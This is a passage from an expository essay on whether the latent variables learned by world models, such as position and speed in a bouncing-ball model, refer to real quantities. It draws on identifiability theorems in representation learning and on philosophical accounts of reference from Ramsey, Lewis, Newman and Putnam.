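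With the two readings of the ball (ignoring noise), starting from $x_1$ gives the initial position and the percentile of the speed. Starting from $x_2$ gives the later position and a percentile that depends only on the difference between position and speed. This second pair is the rotated model again. But the construction does not need normal distributions. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because a nonlinear mixing function can stretch or squeeze any variable into any distribution.

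Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result for modern networks. A representation is disentangled if a change in one underlying factor, such as position, changes only one latent. They showed that for any two or more independent latents $z$ with a probability density, there are infinitely many reversible maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, although every new latent depends on every old one.

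The proof constructs such a map. Suppose position and speed are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a ball has position 0.9 and speed 0.5.

1. Treat each value as a percentile and replace it with the corresponding point of a standard normal distribution. This gives 1.28 and 0.
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives 0.91 and −0.91.
3. Convert back to percentiles, which gives 0.82 and 0.18.

A ball with position 0.5 and speed 0.5 keeps those values. The two balls differ only in position, but they differ in both new latents. The new latents still fill a square evenly, so the test that exposed a plain rotation does not detect this change. A decoder can reverse the three steps and draw the same frames as before.

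Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images, with 50 random starting points for each configuration. The starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not pick out the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors. A later paper on the same work, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the theorem does not account for any structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally converge on the true factors. The theorem still implies that any such success depends on assumptions, stated or unstated, about the data and the learner.

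### What removes the ambiguity

**Time.** Locatello and colleagues set aside the order of frames, which a learner watching video can use. Suppose the ball's colour drifts slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next, while its size flickers with a correlation of 0.5, and neither affects the other. Rotating these two latents by 45 degrees gives

$$R\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}R^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

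Each rotated latent now has a correlation of −0.2 with the other's value in the previous frame. If the learner may use only latents that evolve separately, this rules out the rotation. If colour and size had each had a correlation of 0.7 with its own previous value, these cross-correlations would have been zero and the rotation undetectable. Hyvärinen and colleagues review results that extend the idea to nonlinear mixtures. Those results typically leave open the order of the latents and a separate rescaling of each. The rescaling may be uneven, so that a step of 0.1 means two centimetres in one part of a latent's range and three in another.

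These results don't apply directly to the ball's position and speed, which do not evolve separately. Speed is what changes position.

**Auxiliary variables.** Sometimes the learner also observes something besides the data, such as a class label. Suppose two machines launch the ball, and each clip is labelled with the machine's name. Machine A produces standardised positions and speeds as before. Machine B produces the same positions, but its speeds have a variance of 4. Under machine B the true latents are still uncorrelated, but the rotated ones have variances of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5, which gives a correlation of 0.6. A learner that looks for latents that are independent under both machines must therefore reject the rotation. Nonlinear versions of this result also leave the order and scaling of the latents undetermined. The method fails if the auxiliary variable doesn't change the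 latents' distributions enough, for instance if both machines are identical.

**Interventions.** Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover both the latents and the causal relations between them. Passive data can leave those relations undetermined even when every variable is observed. If two standardised normal variables have a correlation of 0.6, writing the second as 0.6 times the first plus noise with variance 0.64 fits perfectly, and so does writing the first as 0.6 times the second plus the same amount of noise. Experiments add information. Moving the ball one unit to the right without changing its speed changes $z_1$ alone, but changes $\tilde z_1$ by 0.71 and $\tilde z_2$ by −0.71. Knowing that each intervention affects a single latent therefore rules out the rotation. The order and scale of the latents usually remain undetermined, and latents on which nobody intervenes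 may stay mixed with others.

The assumption that an intervention affects a single latent is a strong one. An action that moves the ball to the right and speeds it up by the same standardised amount changes $\tilde z_1$ but not $\tilde z_2$. If a robot could perform only actions like this one and actions that change only $\tilde z_2$, the same method would return the sum and the difference. The method recovers the quantities that the available actions change one at a time, and whether these are also the natural physical quantities depends on which actions the robot can perform.

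**Built-in physics.** Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, argue that the latents of ordinary world models lack a direct mapping to quantities such as pose and velocity, and that designers should put the mapping in. With measured positions and speeds, one can train particular latents to match them. This removes the ambiguity completely, but only because people have chosen the referents and supplied their values. With weaker information, such as a range in which the position must lie, one can add a penalty for jerky paths:

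$$\sum_t \lVert p_t - 2p_{t+1} + p_{t+2} \rVert^2$$

The penalty is zero when the ball covers equal distances in equal times. It is also zero if $p$ never changes or is measured in different units, so the ranges have to help rule out these cases.

A designer could also require the position latent to grow by exactly the value of the speed latent at every frame. For a ball at constant speed, this excludes the rotation, because $\tilde z_1$ does not grow by $\tilde z_2$. The requirement still leaves the unit, the zero point and the positive direction free. The position latent could also encode where the ball will be three frames later, because that value, position plus three times speed, grows by the speed at every frame too. To rule this out, the design must force the decoder to draw each frame from the position latent alone.

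### Two recent recovery theorems

None of these remedies obviously describes how large networks are trained. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text or video, with generic objectives and no explicit assumptions about the latents. Two recent papers look for conditions closer to this practice.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, define learning a world model as recovering the true latents up to a simple transformation. They assume that a reversible function, $x = \psi(z)$, generates every observation from the latents, and otherwise leave the latents almost unrestricted. They start from the premise that networks which fit the data equally well can still compute different functions, and that training tends to favour simple ones.

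To measure simplicity, they treat every variable as a string of bits with values +1 and −1. Any function of such bits is a sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. For example, the companion essay *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* writes the larger of two bits as

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2$$

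which has degree 2. A network can solve a task directly from the observations, or first compute a code for the latents and then solve the task from the code. In the second case its total complexity is the degree of both steps added together.

A code never reduces the total degree for a single task, but a shared code can reduce it for many tasks. If the tasks are a uniform sample of all possible tasks, however, every code that preserves the information has the same total degree on average, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the true latents. The recovery theorem assumes that tasks with low degree in the true latents are more common than in a uniform sample. Then, as the number of tasks grows without limit, the code with the lowest total degree consists of the true latents, up to their order and sign.

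A ball described by two bits shows the role of this assumption. Let $z_1$ be +1 if the ball is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let $z_2$ be +1 if it is fast and −1 if it is slow. Another code keeps $z_1$ but replaces $z_2$ with the product $w = z_1z_2$, which is +1 if the ball is right and fast or left and slow. No information is lost, since $z_2 = z_1w$. The question "is the ball fast?" has degree 1 in the original code and degree 2 in the new one. For the question "is it right and fast, or left and slow?", the degrees are reversed. Which code gives lower degrees overall therefore depends on which questions come up more often. If most questions were simple in terms of $w$, the same theorem would recover $w$. In effect, the theorem recovers the latents in which the training tasks are simple. It is reasonable to expect people's tasks to be simple in terms of position and speed,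 but this is a fact about the tasks as much as about the ball.

The theorem also requires some tasks whose answer is one of the latents. Zhang and colleagues point out that such tasks can be extremely rare when there are many latents, and they suspect that the theorem often holds without them. The network's architecture matters too, because it affects which functions are simple for the network to compute. In one experiment, the researchers trained transformers to predict the paths of thrown and colliding objects, and gave some of the transformers components better suited to computing polynomials. All the networks had almost no error on the training data, but the modified ones made smaller errors on objects with new speeds and sizes.

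Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study LeJEPA, one of the joint-embedding predictors. Training brings together its codes for two related views, such as nearby frames, and keeps the overall distribution of the codes close to a standard normal so that they don't all become identical. The theorem concerns worlds that meet these conditions:

- The latents are independent, and each evolves independently of the others.
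- Their distribution is the same in both views.
- Each latent's next value is a function of its present value plus independent noise.
- The latents are standard normal and all change at the same rate, $z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is fresh noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1.

Let $h$ be the combined map from the true latents, through the pixels, to the learned code. Training minimises

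$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

By the theorem, $h$ reaches the minimum if and only if $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, so the learned map must be a linear function of the true latents.

Any function of normal variables is the sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between successive views, these parts have correlations of $\rho$, $\rho^2$, $\rho^3$ and so on. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a purely linear code has a correlation of 0.9 between views, but a code with half of its variance in the quadratic part has a correlation of only 0.855. Training penalises any curvature because it makes the codes of successive views less similar.

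The matrix $Q$ can still be the 45-degree rotation. A researcher can't identify this rotation from the training data alone, but could find and undo it with some labelled examples. Klindt and colleagues prove that the rotation makes no difference to planning if the cost of a plan doesn't depend on the choice of axes. A robot could therefore plan perfectly with the sum and difference of position and speed. Its success might be evidence that the latents together represent position and speed, but not that any single latent represents position.

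Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds meeting the first three conditions, only those with normal latents guarantee a linear map. This is consistent with ICA failing on normal latents, because ICA has to separate the individual latents, while Klindt and colleagues accept any rotation of them.

Their experiments with a simulated two-jointed robot arm show how much the conditions matter. The encoder received only images. When the researchers drew the joint angles from the process in the theorem, the code recovered them linearly with an $R^2$ of up to 0.95. When the angles came from the movements of an agent pursuing goals, with the same kind of arm and images, the $R^2$ for the two joints together never exceeded 0.5. The agent's movements broke several conditions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one was responsible. A ball rolling in a box also breaks some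 of them, because its speed drives its position and its position doesn't follow a bell curve.

### When no setting of the model is right

The recovery theorems apply if the world is of the type they assume. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* notes that we should expect a model to be correctly specified in very few situations, and lists how to interpret a misspecified model's parameters among the things its author would like to understand better.

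Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, argues that when a model can't represent the real process, good predictions don't guarantee that its latents are right. Training adjusts the latents only to predict the observables, so if the values that predict best are wrong, nothing in the training will correct them. Calling a variable "the utility function" doesn't make it correspond to anyone's utility. In his simplest example, a straight line is fitted to part of a curve, and its slope depends on which part the data cover.

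Suppose a ball starts at 10 cm per second and friction slows it by 2 cm per second every second. After 0, 1 and 2 seconds it is at 0, 9 and 16 cm. The model does not include friction. It has one latent for the starting position and another for a constant speed. The best straight line through the three points is $0.33 + 8t$, so the model infers a speed of 8 cm per second. Its predicted positions are off by at most 0.67 cm, which could be less than a pixel, but the inferred speed is 20% below the true starting speed.

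If the speed latent is set to its correct starting value of 10, the errors grow to as much as 2.33 cm, even with the best choice of starting position, and the sum of squared errors becomes 13 times as large. Training would therefore push the latent away from the correct value. A million more clips of the same length would not change this. Longer clips would change the inferred speed but not improve it. With readings every second up to five seconds, the model would infer a speed of 5 for the same ball.

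One could instead interpret the latent as the ball's speed halfway through the clip, which is exactly 8 in the short clip and 5 in the long one. That referent is plausible, but it differs from the constant speed that the model's equations describe.

In Steinhardt's main example, a model uses a latent utility to explain which drinks shoppers buy, but does not include the temperature. Suppose the probability of choosing a cold drink is $1/(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is how much the shopper prefers cold to hot. On warm days $u$ is 2 and the probability is 88%, on cool days $u$ is −2 and the probability is 12%, and half the days are warm. Cold drinks then make up 50% of purchases, and a model with a single constant utility fits this share exactly with $u = 0$. But $u = 0$ means the shopper is indifferent between hot and cold drinks, which is not true on any day. In a summer when 90% of days are warm,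 cold drinks will make up about 80% of purchases, and the model will still predict 50%.

Steinhardt describes another distortion, in which the model attributes the effect of temperature to something that varies with it. If the data recorded who was wearing sunglasses, the model might treat sunglasses as a cause of people's taste for cold drinks. Its predictions might improve, but it would be badly wrong about the effect of handing out sunglasses in winter.

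Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) quantify a similar problem in models that infer missing labels from several weaker sources of information. They split the model's error into parts and show that when the model is misspecified, training only on unlabelled data adds a bias that labelled data would avoid. They also give a correction that removes the bias in certain cases.

One reader of Steinhardt's essay thought the problem was in the data, which were either too few or not varied enough to identify the latents. This fits the shopper example better than the ball example. Recording the temperature would allow a better model of the shopper, but no amount of variety in the clips will make a constant-speed model represent friction. Another reader replied that a capable learner wouldn't keep fitting straight lines to an obvious curve, and would try other models until one seemed well specified.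 This is a good answer to the ball example, because the three readings already depart from a straight line, but it doesn't address the rotation example, where the model is perfectly specified and the latents are still undetermined.

Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions under many different conditions, including ones that did not occur. To pass, the model must get right any aspect of a latent that would make an observable difference under one of those conditions. He concedes that it isn't clear how to train for this, since nobody observes the conditions that did not occur. The proposal would expose the constant speed and the indifferent shopper. It would not by itself select position and speed over their sum and difference, since every prediction of one model can be translated into the terms of the other.

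### The assumption that there are true latents

All the recovery theorems are conditional. If the observations come from certain true latents in a certain way, then a certain learner will find them. The theorems don't establish that this condition holds. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that we can't determine from observations alone whether the world's latents are normal, and that the same applies to the non-Gaussian latents of classical ICA.

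The theorems also don't establish that there are true latents. If a world meets the conditions for LeJEPA, we can describe it equally well by replacing two of its latents with their sum and difference, rescaled to unit variance. These are also independent standard normals that change at the same rate, so the theorem applies equally to the new description, with "true latents" now including the sum and difference. (Newman and Putnam raised a more general form of this difficulty for scientific theories as a whole.) One response is to compare models with each other instead of with the truth, as Wentworth and Lorell do when they ask under what conditions one agent's latents must be a function of another's.

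For a simulated ball or a robot arm, it is fairly safe to assume that true latents exist, because researchers can read the position or the joint angles directly from the program. Nobody can do this for intelligence or for the sentiment of a review. A recovery theorem about intelligence would still be valid if there were no such quantity, because the theorem assumes that the quantity exists and implies nothing if that assumption is false.

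## How links to observation give a latent its meaning

Nobody has seen an electron, but physicists can usually tell whether they are talking about the same thing. Many philosophers explain this by the word's role in a theory. On this view, electrons are whatever carries a certain charge, bends a certain way in a magnetic field and leaves a certain track in a detector. Similarly, the ball model's second latent might stand for speed because of how it changes the first latent and, through that, the pixels. A rotated pair of latents predicts the pixels equally well, but this would then be less worrying. The rotated latents have different roles, so they could refer to different quantities, namely the sum and difference of position and speed.

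### From verification to correspondence rules

The logical positivists, most influential in the 1920s and 1930s, wanted to keep invented entities out of science. In the strictest version of their view, the content of a claim is the set of observations that would verify it. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) describes a view of this kind, on which the theory that the moon goes round the earth is a concise way of predicting who will see the moon, where and when. Similarly, "the ball is moving at 10 cm per second" would be shorthand for a prediction about pixels, and a latent for speed would not need to refer to anything more.

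Newman thinks few people can really believe that nothing exists beyond what someone perceives. Nobody watched the solar system form, so on that view astronomers' evidence of how it formed is evidence of nothing. The same problem arises for a ball hidden behind a pillar.

A milder proposal let science use theoretical terms that were tied to observation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the positivists divided the vocabulary of science into observation terms, whose meaning they took to be unproblematic, and theoretical terms, which needed "correspondence rules" to connect them to observation. In the standard notation, $T$ is the set of theoretical postulates, $C$ the set of correspondence rules, and $TC$ the whole theory. According to *Theories and Theoretical Terms*, the rules originally had to be explicit definitions, but Rudolf Carnap, the movement's leading logician, had dropped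 this requirement by 1936–37.

Defining a latent in terms of observations is too strict. If "speed" means the distance a bright patch moves between frames, a ball behind a pillar has no speed, and every new camera needs a new definition. A looser rule, such as "when the ball is in view, the patch moves about this far per frame", still links speed to the pixels, but it lets a hidden ball have a speed and lets "speed" mean the same thing for every camera.

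In the ball model, $T$ consists of the prior and the rule by which speed changes position. $C$ is the decoder, $p(x \mid z)$, which links each combination of position and speed to probabilities for the pixels. In principle, the encoder adds no correspondence rules of its own, because it can be derived from $T$ and $C$ with Bayes' rule. A variational autoencoder's encoder only approximates that result, so it can conflict with the decoder. Joint-embedding predictors have no decoder, so the encoder is their only link to observation.

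### Ramsey's sentence and Lewis's definitions

The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that a theory can do without names for its unobservable entities. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, sets out the method. Write the theory as one long sentence, $T[\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n]$, where the $\tau$s are the new terms. Then replace each new term with a variable and claim only that something fits:

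$$\exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n\; T[x_1, \dots, x_n]$$

For the ball model, the Ramsey sentence is

$$\exists Z_1\, \exists Z_2:\quad (Z_1, Z_2, X) \sim p(z_1, z_2)\; p(x \mid z_1, z_2)$$

In words, there are two quantities that vary as the prior describes and relate to the pixels as the decoder describes. This statement no longer uses the words "position" and "speed", which suits declared latents because they start without names.

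Lewis notes that the Ramsey sentence implies the same sentences as the original theory, apart from those that use the new terms. It therefore organises those shared sentences just as well, which was Ramsey's point. A separate conditional, the Carnap sentence, reintroduces the new terms. For the ball, it is "if any quantities fit this description, then position and speed do". Carnap proposed that the Ramsey sentence states a theory's factual content and the Carnap sentence only helps to fix what the terms mean.

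Lewis goes further and defines the terms. They name the one set of things that fits the theory, exactly or nearly. If there is no such set, or more than one, they name nothing. A constant-speed model of a ball slowed by friction is strictly false, but the ball's average speed over the clip comes close to what the model describes. "Phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning materials release, names nothing because nothing comes close to fitting phlogiston theory.

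Terms can also acquire referents together. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) imagines a detective who thinks a couple committed a series of murders. The detective calls them Jack and Jill and describes what each did and how they are related. If one couple fits the description, both names gain referents at once. The position and speed latents would gain their referents together in the same way.

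In another of Lewis's examples, a theory describes a machine through unnamed states. In state 1, for instance, a certain input produces a certain output and moves the machine to state 2. An engineer later opens the machine and finds that only one set of mechanical states follows these rules. The definitions then imply that these are the states the theory was about, so nobody has to make a separate decision to identify the two. The ball clips of Fraccaro and colleagues came from a program that one could inspect in the same way. If its position and velocity variables were the only things that fitted the model's description, the latents would refer to them.

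### Newman's objection

The account now depends on whether only one set of things fits. The classic doubt about this is older than Lewis's paper. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know the structure of the external world but not its intrinsic qualities. Newman illustrates structure with a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance.

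Newman then points out that if the relation can be anything, the claim that some relation gives the world a certain structure is almost empty. For example, the required structure might link one of four objects to each of the other three and make no other links. Any four objects $a$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have a relation with this structure, because we can define one by listing the pairs $a$ with $\alpha$, $a$ with $\beta$, and $a$ with $\gamma$. We can do the same for any structure and any collection with enough members. Russell's claim therefore implies nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

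Newman argues that his objection holds even if a list of pairs isn't a real relation, because "denoted by letters of different alphabets" picks out the same pairs and is a real relation, if a trivial one. Restricting the claim to important relations doesn't help either, since Russell's theory gives no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect. Newman concludes that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggests something like being next to each other in space and time. Russell answered in a letter of 24 April 1928. Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the published text of the letter is missing a crucial "not", so how Russell took the objection is disputed.

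Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, revived the argument, which applies to Ramsey sentences because they too claim only that something fits. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) shows that a Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that is right about everything observable and has a suitable number of unobservable things. That is hardly more than being right about what we can observe, which is all that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, an anti-realist about unobservables, asks of a theory he accepts.

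### The same objection with a die

This result has a simple statistical version. Suppose a single light sensor points at the right half of the screen, and a model has one latent, the side the ball is on, with each side having probability 1/2. The sensor reads "bright" with probability 5/6 if the ball is on the right and 1/6 if it is on the left. If these probabilities are correct, we would expect 600 bright and 600 dark readings out of 1,200.

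Now suppose you ignore the ball and roll an ordinary die after each reading. If the reading was bright, you write "right" unless the die shows a six, in which case you write "left". If it was dark, you write "left" unless the die shows a six, in which case you write "right". On average this gives 600 entries of "right", as the prior requires, and 500 of them go with bright readings, which is the 5/6 that the decoder requires. The entries of "left" work out the same way with dark readings. The entries therefore fit the Ramsey sentence exactly as well as the ball's side does, although the two differ in about 333 of the 1,200 cases. The entries would fit it even if there were no ball and someone had faked the sensor readings.

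The construction works for every latent variable model that fits its data. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true distribution of the clips and suppose that $p^*(x) = p(x)$. For each clip, draw $z$ at random from the model's own posterior, $p(z \mid x)$. The draws and the clips then have the joint distribution

$$p^*(x)\, p(z \mid x) = p(x)\, p(z \mid x) = p(z)\, p(x \mid z)$$

which is the one that the model describes. If $z$ includes the ball's whole path, the draws even obey the rule that speed changes position. If the model fits imperfectly, the draws fit imperfectly too, but only to the same extent:

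$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(x)\,p(z \mid x)\,\big\|\,p(z)\,p(x \mid z)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(x)\,\big\|\,p(x)\big)$$

The left-hand side measures how far the draws and clips together depart from the model, and the right-hand side measures how far the clips alone do. So the claim that some quantities fit the whole model is no stronger than the claim that the model predicts the pixels. Any unrelated quantity with enough randomness, such as electrical noise in another building, can replace the die. The need for enough randomness corresponds to Newman's condition that there be enough objects.

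This is a serious problem for Lewis's definitions, because the latent names nothing if both the ball's side and the die entries fit the description. Lewis's answer is that the old vocabulary includes every word we understood before the new theory, and some of those words also apply to unobservable things. A person can therefore add to the theory that $Z$ is the location of a solid object, which excludes the die entries. The ball model can't do this because its only fixed terms are the pixels. Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* predicts that anyone who tries to interpret a theory using observation terms alone will have trouble with multiple solutions. His method can give meaning to a latent in a researcher's theory about the network, but it doesn't show that the latent has that meaning in the network itself.

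### Putnam's argument

Could a richer theory, with enough concepts of its own, determine what its terms refer to? Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argues that even a perfect theory of everything could not. His argument has four steps:

1. Take an ideal theory that is consistent and agrees with every observation that anyone will ever make.
2. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, every consistent theory in standard (first-order) logic has a model in the logician's sense, meaning a collection of objects assigned to its words so that all its sentences come out true. If the world is infinite and the theory implies that it is, there is such a collection of the same size as the world.
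3. Replace the objects in the collection, one by one, with things in the world, and make sure that words for observable things still apply to those things.
4. The theory is now true of the world under this assignment of words to things, whatever the world is like.

The assignment agrees with the theory and with all the observations, so Putnam asks what could make it the wrong one. He extends the argument to sense impressions, in which case even "cat" and "dog" lose their fixed referents. He also applies it to the view that the brain is a computer with an internal language. The program for using that language refers only to what is inside the computer, so Putnam doubts that it can determine which outside things the symbols stand for, and the same doubt applies to a trained network.

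The obvious reply is that causal connections tie words to things. Putnam answers that a theory of those connections is just more theory. If we add it to the ideal theory, we can reinterpret the word "causes" along with the other words. Lewis thinks this misstates what a causal theorist requires, which is that words actually refer to their causes, not that some interpretation make the sentence "words refer to their causes" true. Words can meet this requirement whether or not anyone has stated it. Lewis concedes that a sceptic can keep asking what the words in this reply refer to, but that shows only that the sceptic can't lose the debate, not that reference is indeterminate.

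Lewis's reply seems especially strong for learned latents. Putnam thinks that either we interpret our languages or nothing does, but the ball model has no intentions about what its latents should mean. If they refer to anything, it must be because of some fact about the model and its surroundings, not because a description of that fact has been added to the model.

### Natural properties

Lewis himself appeals to real divisions in nature rather than to causation. He proposes that things and properties that match these divisions are better candidates for reference than others. One can refer to the object made up of the coffee in a cup, a nearby sparrow and a left shoe, but it is a poor candidate. The class of silver things is a better candidate than the class of metal things, which is better than the class of green things. The best candidates are fundamental physical properties such as mass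 and charge, and other properties are worse candidates the longer their definitions in terms of the fundamental ones. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making the theory true and choosing natural referents. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* calls making the theory true "fit" and describes naturalness as an additional constraint.

The ball's location and the die entries fit equally well, but the ball's location is the more natural interpretation. It has a fairly short physical definition, while the die entries can be defined only through the sensor readings, the rolls and the model's own probabilities.

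Preferring more natural properties helps much less when the candidates are about equally natural, as with the ball's position now, its position a moment later and the position of its shadow. It also favours physics over social categories. Creditworthiness would need an extremely long definition in terms of mass and charge, so if a bank's model has a latent for it, the latent might count as referring to some simpler property that fits slightly less well.

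Philosophers also disagree about whether nature has such divisions. Lewis reports that Putnam called the idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and answers that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental. Van Fraassen, in a reply to Lewis also titled *Putnam's Paradox*, calls the idea "anti-nominalism" because it treats classes as real and also sorts them into natural and arbitrary ones. Lewis may be right about physics, but his answer doesn't explain why a latent in a network should refer to the more natural of two quantities when the training data doesn't distinguish them.

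### Intervening on the latent

We could instead interpret the decoder as a claim about what would happen if someone changed the latent quantity. If $Z$ is the ball's side, moving the ball from left to right raises the probability of a bright reading from 1/6 to 5/6. Changing "left" to "right" on the sheet of die entries doesn't affect the sensor, so the claim is false of the entries even though they have the right correlations with the readings. To have those correlations, the entries must also be written after the readings arrive, whereas the ball is on one side or the other beforehand.

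Including actions in the model is not enough. If a robot pushes the ball and the model correctly predicts the resulting frames for every push, we can still draw $z$ from $p(z \mid x, a)$, where $a$ is the push. These draws fit the model for every action, just as the earlier ones did without actions. To rule them out, we have to consider changes to the latent quantity itself, which the robot may be unable to make without changing other things too.

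Putnam anticipated an appeal to what would happen under other conditions. If we add a term for "would bring about" to the theory, his construction supplies an interpretation of that term too, which makes all the theory's conditional claims true. But this is the "just more theory" argument again, and Lewis's reply applies to it. The requirement is that moving the ball really changes the pixels, and we can check this by moving the ball in front of a camera.

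A larger problem is that a model trained on passive video contains only the joint distribution of latents and pixels. The interpreter chooses to read its decoder as a claim about interventions. If that choice is reasonable, the ball's side passes the test and the die entries don't. But other things that affect the sensor can also pass, including the light on its way from the ball.

### Settling for structure

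Another response is to accept that we know only structure and argue that this is enough. Structural realists hold that science gets the structure of the world right even when it is wrong about what things are. Their best-known example, from the philosopher John Worrall, is the theory of light. Augustin-Jean Fresnel thought light was a vibration in an elastic ether, which doesn't exist, but his equations for reflected light survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

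Structural realism has some appeal for learned latents. Klindt and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, a network recovers the true latents up to a rotation. Rotations preserve distances, so the network might capture how similar the ball's states are to each other, regardless of which axis is which. But the structural realist has to add that these are distances between states of the ball, because draws from the posterior have exactly the same distribution as the latents, including the distances between them. Newman similarly concluded that Russell's theory needed at least one relation that we know by more than its structure.

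Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, uses structuralism for a different purpose, to classify what researchers assume about the representations in neural networks. The classification depends on three questions:

- Does the paper treat neurons and features as things in their own right, or only as positions in a network of relations?
- Does it treat structure as something that training discovers, or as something that designers and training procedures impose?
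- If training discovers the structure, is it a pattern in particular data or an abstract mathematical object?

Culcu analysed five of an initial 27 papers and classified three as "structural idealism", the view that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it. One treated only structures as real, one also accepted entities but defined them by their place in a structure, and none was structural realist.

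Culcu suggests that machine learning is so abstract that its researchers lean away from realism. The evidence is thin. It comes from five papers, chosen partly for being easy to follow, and Culcu acknowledges that a single person classified them all. The papers are about interpretability, explanation, realism and reasoning with formal ontologies, not about recovering physical quantities from data. Researchers who work on recovering latents routinely compare their results with a known ground truth, which Culcu counts as a sign that researchers think of structure as discovered, so a different five papers might well have given the opposite result. In any case, the classification concerns what researchers assume, which could be wrong.

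### Changing the camera

If links to observation give a latent its meaning, changing those links might change its meaning. Suppose engineers replace the ball model's camera with a thermal camera that shows the ball as dark against a bright background. They have to retrain the decoder, which changes almost every link between latents and pixels. Does the first latent still mean position?

The old links involved theory too. Fraccaro and colleagues used black-or-white pixels, but with a real camera someone would have to choose how bright a pixel must be to count as white, probably picking a level that makes the ball stand out. Philosophers have long doubted that there is a pure language of observation. *Les termes théoriques de Carnap à Lewis* cites Putnam's example of "an object too small to be seen", which uses only everyday observation words but describes something unobservable. What counts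 as observed can also change. If the engineers install a radar gun, speed becomes one of the inputs.

Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* considers what happens to a term's meaning when scientists revise the theory that introduced it. If the current version of the theory always defines its terms, their meanings change constantly without anyone noticing, and two physicists who disagree slightly about a constant mean different things by "electron". If the original version fixes their meanings permanently, a historian of physics may know more about the meaning of "electron" than a physicist does. Lewis thinks either view can be defended, despite its drawbacks, and does not choose between them.

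The thermal camera is a problem for both views. On the first, the latent has a new meaning. On the second, position does not come close to fitting the original description, because the pixels that should be bright are now dark. The problem largely disappears if each decoder describes a particular instrument. The old decoder is then still true of the old camera, even when that camera is not in use, and the new decoder adds a second correspondence rule for the same quantity. People treat temperature this way when they measure it with mercury in one thermometer and electrical resistance in another.

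One can test whether it really is the same quantity by running both instruments together. In the earlier example, a second light sensor, as reliable as the first and with independent errors, would read bright 83% of the time when the ball is on the right. It would read bright only 65% of the time when the die entry is "right", because the entries were based on the first sensor alone. Rolling again with odds that take both sensors into account would fix this, but the new entries would show the same kind of mismatch with a third sensor, while the ball's side fits each new sensor without revision.

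Adding instruments helps to exclude artificial referents, but it can't exclude anything that affects all of the instruments. Two optical sensors aimed at a ball, for example, respond both to the ball and to the light it reflects. A pressure sensor under the ball's track would respond to the ball but not to the light.

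## What makes a latent about the ball and not about the pixels

With a single camera, a latent that tracks the ball also tracks the bright patch the ball makes on the sensor. Philosophers call the ball a distal (more distant) cause of the latent's value and the patch a proximal (nearer) cause. A description of the latent's role in the model often fits both. Some philosophers have therefore tried to explain what a state refers to by looking instead at what causes its values, how it came to respond that way, and what the system uses it for. They were mostly thinking of animals' brains, and wanted a theory that doesn't require anyone to interpret the brain.

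Let $z$ be the ball model's position latent and $F$ a feature of the world. Each theory gives a condition for $z$ to refer to $F$, and three cases help to test it:

- The image: $z$ varies with the ball's position and varies equally well with the position of the patch. The theory should choose between them or explain why it doesn't have to.
- The painted ball: someone paints a ball on the wall, and $z$ takes the value it would have for a real ball there. The theory should allow this to be an error.
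- The chance network: a network's random starting weights happen to be exactly those that training would have produced. With 10,000 weights of 16 bits each, the odds are one in $2^{160{,}000}$, but nothing rules it out. The theory should settle whether this network's $z$ refers to anything.

Donald Davidson made the last kind of case famous in 1987 by imagining a lightning bolt in a swamp that happens to assemble an exact copy of him.

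### Information

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a signal carries the information that something is so if the signal, together with background conditions, makes it certain, and it would not have been certain otherwise. For the latent this means

$$P(F \mid z) = 1$$

If only the ball can make a bright patch in this room, then $z = 30$ guarantees that the ball is 30 cm from the left wall. But it also guarantees that the patch is in a certain place, so the condition doesn't choose between them. Relaxing the demand for certainty doesn't help the ball. The encoder computes $z$ from the pixels $X$, which in turn depend on the ball's position $B$, and it follows that

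$$I(Z; B) \le I(Z; X)$$

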